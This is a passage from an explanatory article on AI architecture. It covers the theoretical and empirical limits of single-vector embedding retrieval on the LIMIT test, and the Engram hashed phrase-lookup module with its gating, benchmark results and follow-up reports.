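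The proof bounds how many queries fit in the space. Two queries that return different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around them do not overlap. All these balls lie inside a larger ball of radius 1 + γ. The larger ball has (1 + 1/γ)^d times the volume of a small one, so there can be at most (1 + 1/γ)^d such queries.

With a gap of 0.2 and a million documents, returning every possible pair requires at least 12 dimensions, returning every set of 100 requires at least 425, and returning every set of 1,000 requires at least 3,296. The researchers also adjusted document and query vectors to return every pair in small collections, without requiring the vectors to come from text. Extrapolating from these experiments, they estimate that 1,024 dimensions can return every pair among about 4 million documents, and 4,096 dimensions can do so for about 250 million.

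A simple test called LIMIT contains 50,000 short descriptions of what invented people like and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?", each with two correct documents. The embedding models struggled to place even 20 percent of the correct documents among their top 100 results. BM25, an older method that matches words, was almost perfect. In a knowledge graph, the question about apples would be just the query "?, likes, apples".

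Word matching has the opposite weakness, because it can miss documents that use a synonym for a word in the query. In a smaller version with 46 documents, the researchers replaced the liked items in the documents with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89 percent, while the score of one embedding model, Qwen3 Embedding, fell by 38.9 percent.

The failures on LIMIT must be partly due to how embedding models turn text into vectors, because the theorem alone does not explain them. When the researchers adjusted the vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough for the small version, but embedding models with up to 4,096 still could not solve it. Training one of them on similar questions barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 questions correctly with the 46 documents in its prompt, so a language model can correct a poor ranking if the right documents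 are among those it receives. But reading every document in a large collection for each question would be far too slow.

### A lookup table inside the model

Another kind of hybrid puts the table inside the model. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that transformers waste early layers rebuilding fixed phrases. In one example they cite, a model took about six layers to go from representing "Wales" at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" as a country to representing it as the person. Their module, Engram, fetches a vector for such a phrase in one step.

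Engram merges variants such as "Apple" and "apple", then uses the last two and the last three tokens as keys. A table with a row for every possible combination would be too large, so a hash function turns each combination into a row number. Suppose "Princess", "of" and "Wales" are numbered 4, 9 and 2. A simple hash could join them into 492, divide by 7 and use the remainder, 2, as the row number. An unrelated phrase whose tokens are numbered 1, 1 and 4 gives 114, which also has the remainder 2, so the two phrases share a row. In a second table that divides by 11, the phrases get rows 8 and 4. Engram uses eight tables for each phrase length and joins the fetched vectors, so two phrases are unlikely to share every row.

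The fetched vector e is the same wherever the phrase occurs, so the model decides from the context how much of it to use. It computes a key k and a value v from e, and compares the key with the current hidden state h:

gate = σ(h · k / √d).

Here h and k are normalized, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the gate is 0.9, the module passes on 90 percent of v. The gate can fall close to zero when the phrase does not fit the context. After a small adjustment, the module adds the result to the hidden state. In the main experiment, the module did this at layers 2 and 15.

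Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many MLPs in each layer but uses only a few for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, with about 3.8 billion active for each token, and were trained on the same text. The Engram model had fewer MLPs and used the saved parameters for a table with 5.7 billion parameters.

| Test | Without Engram | With Engram |
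|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Facts about entities, many of them obscure (PopQA) | 19.2 | 19.4 |
| Mixed reasoning (BBH) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| Finding several items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The gains on TriviaQA and PopQA were among the smallest, although a lookup table might be expected to help most with facts. The researchers attribute this to the table relieving the early layers of some work, which leaves more of the model for other tasks. In support of this, hidden states at layer 5 of the Engram model were most similar to those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

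Switching off the Engram model's table after training reduced its TriviaQA score to 29 percent of normal, while its score on a reading test fell only to 93 percent. The model therefore depends on the table for many facts. A model trained without a table scored almost as well on TriviaQA as the intact Engram model, so the table seems mainly to hold facts that the MLPs would otherwise have stored. Part of the drop may also come from running the model without a table it was trained to use.

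The table cannot replace the rest of the model. In smaller experiments, the best results came from giving the table 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token. With a much larger share, the models got worse. The row numbers depend only on the text, so a computer can fetch the rows in advance from ordinary memory. A table with 100 billion parameters slowed the tested models by at most 2.8 percent.

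Engram matches its keys exactly, like a database, but its rows contain learned vectors that nobody can read as statements. Several phrases share each row, so changing a row to correct one fact could affect all of those phrases.

Other developers have adopted similar designs. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with hashed phrase tables and gates, and proposes a version that builds phrase vectors from a model's existing embeddings without further training. But the benefit depends on the rest of the model. According to *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the two Metis-1.6 models, training almost completely closed the gates in both, so removing the table barely hurt performance. The report suggests that the models' first two layers already combined neighbouring tokens, and that phrases sharing a row added too much noise.

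Evidence from another model casts some doubt on the second explanation. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes a variant called Engram-Nine, which gives the most frequent phrases their own rows. Its loss was no lower with the same number of parameters. But the rarer phrases still shared rows, so noise from them could still matter. The next Metis model will have a table of 50 billion parameters, meant to hold rare facts.
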